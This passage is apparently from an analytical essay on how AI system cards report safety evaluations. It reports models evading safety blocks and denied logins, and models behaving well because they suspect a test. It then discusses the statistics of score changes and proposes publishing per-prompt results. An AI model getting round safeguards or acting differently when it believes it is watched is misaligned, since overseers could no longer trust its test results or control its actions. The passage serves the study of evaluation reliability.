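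The two models could still have interpreted the tasks differently. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would produce a uniform shift that no comparison of items can detect. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed these signs, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

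For two other tests in the September card, OpenAI wrote the items only after it finished training Astra. In one, a safety check has just blocked an action, and the model fails if it tries to get around the block. Sol failed in 5% of runs and Astra in none. In the other, the obstacle is a warning such as a denied login, and the failure rate was 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. OpenAI tested both models on the same items, and Astra couldn't have trained on them. Astra may have trained on similar situations, but these two comparisons avoid more of the problems in this section than any other comparison here.

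### What readers could check with item-level data

The cards report total scores, which don't show whether a change is larger than chance would produce. In the May card, OpenAI used McNemar's test to compare GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant. The decline of 5.1 points on sexual content was statistically significant, but the decline of 7.7 points on hate was not. The result depends on how many prompts there are and how many changed in each direction. On 200 prompts, a five-point decline could mean that ten prompts went from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time. The same decline could also mean that 30 prompts went from pass to fail and 20 from fail to pass, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 20% of the time.

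Extremism is an exception because readers can work out how many prompts changed from the published scores. Every extremism score in the May and August cards is a multiple of 1/53, so the category probably has 53 prompts, and one answer changes the score by almost two percentage points. GPT-5.3 Instant passed them all in May and GPT-5.5 Instant passed 50, so exactly three prompts must have changed, all from pass to fail. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that the decline wasn't significant.

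AILuminate's random split avoids much of the linking problem. If a system gave violating responses to 2% of the practice prompts and 3% of the official ones, the gap would be about five standard errors. Chance differences between the sets probably wouldn't explain it, unless many prompts were near-copies of each other. If the graders and settings were the same, the developer may have tuned the system to the practice set. A gap of the same size between OpenAI's standard set and its Production Benchmarks would not be evidence of tuning, because the second set is harder by design.

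Developers have good reasons to keep their prompts private, but they could still publish the result for each prompt. A table with one row per model, one column per anonymous prompt, and a pass or fail in each cell would not reveal the prompts' content. If prompts kept the same numbers from one system card to the next, readers could see which ones OpenAI had added, removed or regraded. They could also calculate a score on only the unchanged prompts and check whether a reported gain came from the whole test or from a few prompts. Labels for the hazard, the grader's version and any resemblance to training data would let them test the most likely spurious explanations for the gain.
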